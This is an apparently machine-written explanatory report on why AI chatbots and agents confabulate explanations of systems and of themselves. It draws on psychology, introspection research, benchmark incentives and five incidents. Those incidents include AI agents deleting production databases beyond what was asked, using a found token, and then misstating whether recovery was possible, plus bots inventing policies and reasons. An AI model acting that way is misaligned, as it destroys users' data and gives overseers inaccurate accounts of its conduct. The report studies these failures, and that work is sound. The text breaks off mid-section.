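# Confabulated Technical Explanations of AI Systems, and How to Check Them

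## What a confabulated explanation of an AI system is

A confabulated explanation of an AI system is a plausible account of how the system works, or of why it did something, that has no basis in the system's design or behaviour. This report covers explanations given by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask a chatbot about itself and about other companies' AI products, and it often gives a detailed answer whether or not the model has any information to draw on.

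Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot how a rival company's search assistant decides which web pages to cite. The chatbot replies that the assistant gives each page a score, with 40 per cent of the weight on the site's reputation, 35 per cent on agreement with other pages and 25 per cent on recency, and that it drops any page scoring below 0.62. The rival company has never published a ranking formula, and the 0.62 cutoff does not appear in any source. The chatbot ran no search and had no document about the assistant to consult.

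The journalist is the questioner, the chatbot is the explainer, and the search assistant is the target system. The whole reply is an account, made up of claims that a reader can check one by one: the three weights, the threshold, and the less obvious claim that a fixed scoring formula exists. The explainer and the target system can also be the same system, as when the journalist asks the chatbot why it recommended an article a minute ago.

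### Confabulation, lying, error and hallucination

Confabulation means producing a plausible account to fill a gap in knowledge, with no intent to deceive and no basis in what happened. It differs from lying because a liar has a view of the truth and sets out to hide it. It also differs from an ordinary error, which has a basis, but a bad one. If someone relies on last year's manual and describes last year's product, a critic can point to the page behind the mistake. A confabulated figure such as the 0.62 has no source to point to.

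"Hallucination" is the more common word for false output from language models, but it is broader than "confabulation" and also covers errors such as wrong dates and summaries that contradict the text they summarise. Some definitions of it also exclude the chatbot's reply to the journalist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) quotes one that counts output as a "faithfulness hallucination" when it diverges from the user's input or contradicts itself, and the reply does neither.

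The clause about intent needs some care when applied to machines, because a model could in principle produce a false account to hide something, and that account might have exactly the same wording as a confabulated one. Calling an account a confabulation is therefore a claim about how it was produced, and that claim needs evidence too.

The term "confabulation" comes from neuropsychology. In *Introduction*, an essay on what confabulation is, Hirstein gives the example of a man who retired from his office job twenty years ago but, when asked what he did yesterday, says he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Patients like him do not acknowledge that their memory has failed, and they seem to believe what they say. Later writers extended the term to people with no obvious memory disorder, such as patients who deny that they are blind, and its proper scope remains in dispute. Hirstein's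 2005 book *Brain Fiction* uses the term in the wider sense. A review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, also titled *Brain Fiction* (2006), reports his definition: a person confabulates when he keeps making claims without good grounds and does not realise that the grounds are missing, though he ought to. This definition does not require the claims to be false, so a confabulated claim can be true by luck.

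Langdon's *Confabulation and delusion* explains that Hirstein traces confabulation to two faults, an error of knowledge and a failure to detect and curb the invented story. Hirstein suggests that the second is common to every form of confabulation. The journalist's chatbot can hardly be faulted for lacking an unpublished formula; it went wrong because nothing stopped it from giving an invented one.

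Healthy people also give baseless reasons for ordinary choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

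Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by reporting a cause that fits their general theory of what causes what, not by remembering how they made the choice. Such an explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be the obvious one. They acknowledged that some shoppers in their stocking study may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the study concerns the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the deciding itself. That may be right about introspection, but someone who asks why an AI system did something is asking for a cause.

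Bortolotti (2017) notes in *Stranger than Fiction* that people who confabulate about a choice need not be wrong about the attitude they report. A shopper can really prefer the item they chose and still give an ill-grounded reason for preferring it. Similarly, an explainer can correctly describe what an AI system did but have no grounds for the explanation of why the system did it.

### Plausible, supported, faithful

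An account is plausible if it sounds right to a reader. A claim is supported if a document, log, piece of code or experiment provides evidence for it. An account is faithful if it matches what caused the target system's behaviour.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers who build explanation tools for language software to distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match the model's reasoning. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They also argued that human raters cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so raters measure plausibility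 instead.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be confabulated. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlighting never reflects what the model computed.

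They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the computation leaves something out. There is no settled way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Support is easier to check, because a reader with the right document can often do it in minutes, but a supported explanation is not necessarily faithful. Four invented claims about the search assistant show how an explanation can have one of these properties and lack another.

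| Claim | What lies behind it | Plausible | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer pages rank higher | A guess that happens to be right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recency carries 25 per cent of the weight | A guess; no such weight exists | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant cites at most five pages | A help page older than the latest update, which raised the limit | Yes | Yes, for the old version | No |
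| Pages with very short titles rank lower | The current code | Not very | Yes | Yes |

If a checker finds no source for the first claim, it is unsupported but could still be true. The third claim shows why it matters to check the date on the document.

### What a language model can draw on

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the model runs about once for each token in the answer. In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations or hidden states. These computations use fixed numbers called weights, which are set by training the model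 first to predict a vast quantity of text and then to produce the sort of answers the developer wants.

The model generates sentences the same way whether or not a source supports them. No step checks whether the search assistant has a threshold of 0.62. The model can produce a figure like 0.62 because it is a likely continuation of a sentence about thresholds. Many operators attach a search tool, which adds the pages it finds to the text the model works from.

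The information available to an explainer therefore depends on a few factors, which differ when the explainer is explaining itself. In the list of these factors, "system prompt" means the operator's instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and "system card" means the document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and safeguards at release.

| Kind of access | When explaining another system | When explaining itself |
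|---|---|---|
| Training text, up to a cutoff date | Whatever developers, researchers and reporters had published about the system by then | Writing about language models in general and about earlier models, plus any self-description the developer trained in; its own system card usually comes out after the cutoff |
| System prompt | Usually nothing about the target | Often the product's name, its tools and some of its rules |
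| Documents or logs placed before it | Only what a person or a search tool supplies | The same |
| Observed behaviour | Outputs that someone pastes in, or that the explainer gets by running the target | Its own earlier words in the conversation |
| Internal activations | None in ordinary use | At work in the computation; how far an answer can report them is in dispute |

When asked about the rival's assistant, the journalist's chatbot had only the first row to draw on, and nobody had published the formula. Researchers can access the last row artificially, using tools that ordinary chatbot users don't have. For example, Google's PAIR research group describes Patchscopes, a method that copies hidden representations from one prompt into another so that a model puts their content into words.

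A model can also describe itself correctly from its training alone. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model because its training included that fact, without inspecting its own architecture.

### Whether a chatbot can recall how it chose its words

A common argument holds that a model cannot report why it wrote an earlier sentence. The interface through which software calls a model typically keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole transcript with each new question. The transcript contains only words. On this view, the computation that selected those words is gone, so a model asked to explain a sentence is in the same position as a stranger reading it, and any reason it gives can match the original process only by coincidence.

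Most current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, in which the hidden states for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A new question at the end of the conversation therefore leaves the states for the earlier text unchanged. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and shows that the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results so the software doesn't have to recompute them, amounts to an exact record of the model's internal state. If the software has discarded the cache, running the same model on the same transcript rebuilds it, apart from rounding differences. The model uses this cache to compute every later token, so it has more than the words of the transcript available when it answers "why did you write that?"

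A model may not use its earlier states well even when they are available. When it processes a later token, each layer can use only what the model computed for earlier tokens before that layer, so a result that took most of the layers to compute becomes available with few layers left to process it. The random draw that selects each token happens outside the network and leaves no record except the token. A product that trims long transcripts or switches the conversation to a different model also loses the original states.

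Experiments show that models can make some use of earlier states, but inconsistently. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added an activation pattern for a concept such as love or death to a 32-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The wording of the first turn was always the same and contained no clue to the injection. When the researchers asked the question without further explanation, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When they added a passage explaining how cached states could carry such information, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same passage cut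 accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that either model monitors its own thinking.

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic bear more directly on whether a model can report its reasons. He forced a Claude model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it had not. When he planted the activation pattern for bread before the forced word, the model tended to say that it had meant the word, and made up an explanation for why it had thought of bread. Planting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's judgement about whether it had meant the word therefore drew on its earlier internal states, but the reason it gave was invented. In a separate test, the best models of the time, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named a planted concept in only about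 20 per cent of trials under the best settings.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar split in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of humans, in which people correctly sense that something is unusual but make up a story about what it was. Even the model's detection of injections is weaker evidence than it looks, because at many layers it answered "yes" just as often when asked whether some other model had received an injection.

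So the claim that a chatbot has only its words to go on is wrong, but it is still a fair guide for anyone who wants a chatbot's reasons. These models detected a weak trace of a single concept that an experimenter had planted, and explaining why a model preferred one article to another would require much more.

### Fluent accounts without grounding

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such answers are not explanations of mechanism. Suppose a model has produced an output O, and a user asks for an explanation E. To generate E, the model runs again and produces another sequence of likely tokens. An explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, weights or activations that contributed to O. Established tools such as LIME and SHAP derive their results from the behaviour of the model they explain, but E has no such grounding. Asking for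 O and E in a single prompt may change O, but it still gives E no grounding. Sarkar thinks that even "rationalisation" implies too much self-examination, and coins "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation but is outside the thing it explains.

The argument assumes that the model has no access to information about how O came about when it generates E. This assumption looks safe for training data and weights, since a model cannot tell which documents taught it a given fact. The injection experiments have since weakened it somewhat for activations. It holds with no significant exceptions when a model explains another company's product, so Sarkar's argument applies more strongly to the journalist's question than to the self-explanations it was written about. How often self-explanations prove faithful when tested is a separate, experimental question.

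Sarkar thinks the answers can still be useful. Someone who has asked an AI tool for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and can check the model's description against the formula itself. Sarkar proposes that when a user asks a chatbot to explain its own output, the chatbot should first say that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against what it wrote.

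Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes the broader argument that confabulation follows from what these systems are built to do. Citing Hirstein and Nisbett and Wilson, the paper argues that a model asked for an explanation returns statistically probable text, and that the probability is relative to its training data and not to the physical facts. It borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton between explanations that are "lovely", meaning elegant and satisfying, and explanations that are likely to be true. Training on text that people find compelling favours the lovely ones. How much this matters depends on what the explainer can observe, which the paper expresses as an "observability gap":

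$$\text{Gap}(C, O) = 1 - \frac{I(O; C)}{H(C)}$$

Here $C$ stands for the true causes of a system's behaviour and $O$ for the signals available to the explainer. $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the causes, and $I(O;C)$ is how much of that uncertainty the signals remove. A gap of 0 means the signals remove all of the uncertainty, and a gap near 1 means they remove almost none.

Chacón Sartori tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, a language model chose among 12 compiler directives to speed up programs, with only coarse hardware counters as evidence of what the processor was doing. Its choices helped 72 per cent of the time, but its stated reasons matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, it predicted that a change would reduce cache misses (failed lookups in the processor's fast memory). The program ran about 1.3 per cent faster at best, but the miss rate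 stayed at around 22.17 per cent. In the second task, the model tuned a neural network's training settings and was given the error and gradient figures directly. Its reasons matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of its actions helped.

The study covered only two tasks and one model architecture, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty on the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. The tasks also differed in more than observability. The accounts stayed coherent throughout partly because the required output format enforced coherence, which the study did not measure separately.

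Still, the second task counts against the strongest form of the paper's argument. Once the relevant figures were in its input, a system built for plausibility gave reasons that fitted the measurements nine times out of ten. Such a system can therefore give an account that has a basis, and whether it does depends largely on the kinds of access it had. The journalist's chatbot had no measurements of the rival's assistant and no published text about its formula, so the gap for its 0.62 is at or very near 1.

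## Recorded cases, and how each was settled

The journalist's search assistant is an invented example. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the press reported five real incidents in which people asked a chatbot or a coding agent about a product, a decision or its own conduct, got a confident answer, and could later check at least part of it against the facts. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and change files.

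Reporters covered these incidents because the answers had cost someone money, embarrassed a company or made a good joke. The incidents don't provide an error rate, since nobody counted the correct answers the same products gave in the same weeks. They do show what evidence it took to settle each claim and who had it.

### Cursor's one-device policy (April 2025)

In April 2025, the AI coding assistant Cursor began logging customers out when they switched devices, and some wrote to customer support to ask why.

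Fortune reported that the reply came from "Sam" and called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the email, Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". eWeek took that sentence from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The quoted phrase contains three claims: that a limit exists, that Cursor set it on purpose, and that its purpose is security.

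Cursor had no such policy. "Sam" was an AI support bot, and it had made the policy up. The logouts were real, but customers had already reported them.

Three hours later, a Cursor representative settled the matter on Reddit, replying that the company had no such policy, that customers could use Cursor on several machines, and that the email was a mistake by an AI support bot, according to dev.ua. The company's word is close to conclusive on such a claim, because a policy exists only if someone at the company has adopted it. Several customers had meanwhile taken the email as official and announced on Reddit that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, later apologised.

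Those customers could not easily have caught the mistake by experiment. Anyone who tested the policy by logging in on a second machine had a good chance of losing the first session, as they would if the policy were real. The bot had offered the policy as an explanation for these logouts, so seeing another one was no evidence that the policy existed. The denial also did not explain what was causing the logouts. Finding that out takes someone who can read the code that manages login sessions.

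### Soundslice's tablature player (July 2025)

Soundslice is a website for musicians. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back, edit and practise from. ASCII tablature is a much cruder guitar notation typed with ordinary keyboard characters.

ChatGPT told users who wanted to hear ASCII tablature to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there, but the site had never supported that format. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) is the founder's account of how he found out. Over a few months, he noticed screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing tablature in the scanner's error logs. They puzzled him for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got the same instructions. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* tells the same story.

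Holovaty knew his own product, so he could tell immediately that the feature didn't exist, but he spent weeks finding out why strangers kept uploading screenshots. The error log recorded the failed uploads but not the advice that prompted them, so he had to reproduce the advice. Users could discover that the feature was missing by trying it once, as each person whose upload failed had done.

Nothing in the case suggests that ChatGPT intended to deceive people, though Holovaty wrote that it was "outright lying" to them. The claim was a wrong guess but a plausible one, because a site that plays back sheet music is a likely place to find a tablature player.

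The company considered putting disclaimers all over the product, but instead built a tablature importer and changed the scanner's on-screen text to tell people about it. Holovaty was glad to help users but uneasy about developing features in response to misinformation. The importer made ChatGPT's claim true, so people who find it on Soundslice may conclude that ChatGPT was right all along. To see the mistake, a checker needs to know when ChatGPT gave its answer and when the feature appeared.

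### Replit's rollback (July 2025)

Replit provides an AI agent that builds software for its users. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, asked the agent what had happened, whether he could get the data back, and why it had acted as it did.

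LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's posts of 18 July, in which he relayed the agent's answer about recovery. The agent said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent explained its actions by writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Asked to rate its own bad behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe.

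Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked. Replit had described the feature in its "quick start" documentation, which The Stack quotes. A rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and discards every later change, including changes to the database.

Reading the documentation would have taken a few minutes and been enough to cast doubt on the agent's claim, though not quite to refute it. Replit wrote there that a rollback affects the user's "entire development environment", but its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which the live app uses. A careful reader could have wondered whether a rollback would also restore that database. The successful rollback settled the question.

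A rollback also discards any good work done since the checkpoint and, by Replit's own description, the agent's conversation context. Anyone who wants to keep the agent's statements as evidence should copy the conversation before trying the rollback.

The agent's statement about panic is a different kind of claim, because Replit had no document that could confirm it and Lemkin had no button he could press to test it. The score of 95 had even less support, since its scale was undefined. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. His response confirmed the deletion but did not address the agent's stated motive. The repair did not depend on that motive, because an agent that cannot reach the production database cannot delete it.

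### Grok's suspension from X (August 2025)

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network X, where it answers users' posts. X briefly suspended that account on 11 August 2025, and users asked Grok why.

Grok gave conflicting answers about its suspension. At first it denied that anything had happened and, according to Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* (2025), dismissed screenshots of the suspended account as images from July that showed an earlier glitch. In another reply, which NDTV reproduces, it wrote that official details were unclear. Elsewhere it attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, for which it cited the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International. It added that X had flagged its posts under the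 rules on hateful conduct.

The London Economic found another version, in which X had suspended Grok for "identifying an individual in adult content", which breached a policy on intimate images, and had lifted the suspension "after refinements". Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers.

Little public information exists about the suspension, and the reports conflict. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) states that X gave no official explanation, while Gizmodo reports that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". The Hill asked X's press team for comment and got no immediate reply. Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and said Grok did not know the reason.

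The adult-content version has some circumstantial support. The London Economic cites a *Rolling Stone* report that Grok's last reply before the suspension went to a user who wanted it to identify a woman in a pornographic video. The timing does not prove that this reply caused the suspension. Musk's remark does not rule it out, since the "dumb error" could have been a filter wrongly flagging that reply or another post. X might also have acted on more than one post, so the Gaza and adult-content versions could each be partly right. Both contradict Grok's denial that X had suspended it at all.

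Musk owned both companies and had an interest in playing the matter down, so his explanation of the cause deserves some caution. His second remark, about what information Grok had, is easier to accept. X made the decision outside the model, so the reason could reach Grok only if someone put it into the model's input. Grok would probably have given the same reason each time if someone had done so, but its answers varied, which suggests that it had received nothing.

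The conflicting replies and Musk's statement together showed that Grok was not a reliable source on its own suspension, but they did not establish why X suspended it. If one of Grok's explanations later proves correct, it will still have been a guess.

The specific answers nonetheless spread further than the vague one. RTHK put the Gaza row in its headline, although the article noted that there was no official explanation. Grok's reply that details were unclear made no headline, though it was the only one consistent with the public record.

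### The PocketOS "confession" (April 2026)

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command wiped the storage volume that held the database and appeared to delete PocketOS's backups too. According to the founder, Jer Crane, all this took nine seconds.

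Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints the reply. The agent recited two rules, one against guessing and one against destructive commands, and wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It also wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had acted on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch.

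Much of this account is accurate, unlike the accounts in the other four cases. The accurate parts are those the agent could read from its input.

HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as writing that the rules the agent quoted were "consistent with Cursor's documented system-prompt language and our project rules". A coding agent has its system prompt and project rules in its context when it answers, so it can copy them. "Consistent with" is weaker than "identical to", but anyone with both files could compare the wording in minutes. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, forbids destructive *git* commands. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a delete order to a hosting company is not a git command. The agent addressed this difference by arguing that deleting a volume is "far worse" than the git operations named in the rule.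 That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but it makes the agent's claim to have broken every principle less exact than it sounds.

There is also evidence of the actions from outside the conversation. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He prints the command and confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The transcript can show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the log can show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation during the session. The log cannot show what the model had learned from such pages in training.

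In its confession, the agent overstated the damage when it called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". The command itself was irreversible, since Railway's API at that time deleted volumes at once and offered no way to undo it. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data. Crane had also thought at first that the data couldn't be recovered, and had gone back to a three-month-old backup. His mistake was an ordinary error and not a confabulation, because he had evidence for his belief. Railway's dashboard showed no backups, and Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reports that he had found a line in Railway's documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

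The motive is harder to establish, because a command log doesn't record guesses or intentions. The log would show a credential error followed by a deletion, and a stranger reading those two lines would probably suggest the same motive the agent gave. A plan the agent wrote before running the command would be better evidence than its confession, which came afterwards, in reply to a question from Crane that assumed the deletion needed a reason.

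The motive was soon repeated anyway. Live Science wrote that the agent "reportedly decided on its own" to fix the problem by deleting data, and Abdelwahab wrote that it had decided deletion was a reasonable step. Neither cites evidence for this beyond the order of events and what the agent and its user had said. When a journalist and the hosting company both repeat the motive, it can look better supported than it is.

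In its confession, the agent also leaves out causes it had no way to see, and takes all the blame itself. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions made through the API, which the agent used, could not. Abdelwahab calls this a fault and says Railway has since corrected it. He also concedes that the steps for creating a token made it too easy to create one with access to the whole account. Crane had created this token to manage web domains and, as Financial Express reports, did not know that it could delete anything. Gizmodo's writer doubted that a chatbot could assign blame accurately after such a mistake, and thought that such a forceful confession would make him worry that he had made the mistake himself.

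Settling the case therefore took several checks. Crane compared the recited rules with Cursor's published prompt language and his own project rules, Railway confirmed the command, and the restored data disproved the claim that the loss was permanent. The motive remains a supposition. The distinction between established facts and supposed motive matters again in the November 2026 accusations against Claude.

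### The cases side by side

Replit and PocketOS each have two rows in the table because in both cases the agent mixed verifiable claims with a motive that nobody could check.

| Case | What the model could draw on | Kind of claim | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Training text, the customer's message and whatever Cursor had supplied; no such policy existed to be found | A company's rule | One question to Cursor's staff; a reply within hours |
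| Soundslice | Training text and any pages it searched; no such feature existed | A product's feature | One attempted upload for a user; weeks for the founder to trace the advice |
| Replit: rollback | The conversation and its tools; the answer was in public documentation | A product's limits | Minutes to read the documentation; one rollback, at the price of later work |
| Replit: "panicked" | Its own earlier words and actions | A motive | No document or log could settle it |
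| Grok | By Musk's account, nothing about X's decision | The reason for someone else's decision | Nothing, to see that the answers conflicted; the real reason needs X's records |
| PocketOS: rules and actions | Its system prompt, the project rules and its command log | A record of instructions and events | Minutes with the files; a statement from Railway for the command |
| PocketOS: "guessed", "to fix" | The same log, read after the fact | A motive | No log could settle it; an earlier written plan would help |

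## Why questioning makes a model supply detail

In all five recorded cases, the unsupported claims came in reply to a question, partly because a chatbot produces nothing until someone writes to it. But the wording of a question also affects what kind of reply the model gives, and that reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next one. Training also gives the model some tendency to answer when it could decline, before a user types anything.

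### Guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces such answers to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model can still learn that a date usually follows "was born on", but it has no basis for preferring one date to another. It will probably produce a date, and the date will almost certainly be wrong.

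Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is producing statements. The other is judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the judging task if it counts a statement as valid whenever its probability of producing that statement exceeds a set threshold. They prove that

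$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid with how often those statements occur in the text.

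For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that could not tell right from wrong birthdays would misjudge about half the statements, so its error rate would be close to 100 per cent if it were well calibrated. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so false statements on the web are not needed to explain the guesses.

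A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated and has a large $\delta$. Later training could therefore remove the guesses, and developers do try to reduce them, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade their models works against this.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. Suppose instead that the grader subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the grader chooses. The expected score of a guess is then

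$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. If $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and the expected score falls from 0.2 to $0.2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at $p = 0.2$ | Expected score at $p = 0.8$ |
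|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The same incentive favours specific answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a student who bluffs on a question about a date writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn", because the vague answer has no chance of a mark. Suppose a grader marked the journalist's chatbot separately on the three weights and the 0.62 cutoff, and each figure had a 0.2 chance of being right, which is generous. With no penalty for wrong answers, giving all four figures would earn 0.8 points on average, against 0 for leaving them out. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong figure, it would lose 8.8 points on average.

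Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The grading in the tenth, WildBench, is closer to how someone might grade an explanation. A language model scores replies from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that admitting ignorance may score below a fair reply that contains made-up material.

The exam argument concerns the stages after pretraining, when developers use test scores to choose among models and training methods. Those choices plausibly affect a chatbot's habits, though the evidence is indirect. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten correctly objects that a model does not guess during pretraining. Its score there depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next, so it isn't clear what penalising a guess would mean.

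Some of that evidence comes from the *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. The paper also reports a test of a simple remedy on four larger models, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject it.

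Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the question itself. The four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had declined every question. All four models date from 2025, and SimpleQA tests short facts, not explanations of how a system works. But the result suggests that telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer will not stop it from guessing.

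### Recognising a name can switch off the refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of what determines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a substitute for some of them, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme.

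For a given prompt, researchers can then draw a graph of which features raise or lower the activity of which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they turn groups of features up or down in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Researchers first tested the model with a made-up name. When they used it as a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When they asked the question in the chat format, it apologised and said that it had no record of such a person. The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active for chat prompts in general fed into this group, which suggests that the model declines by default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group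 further.

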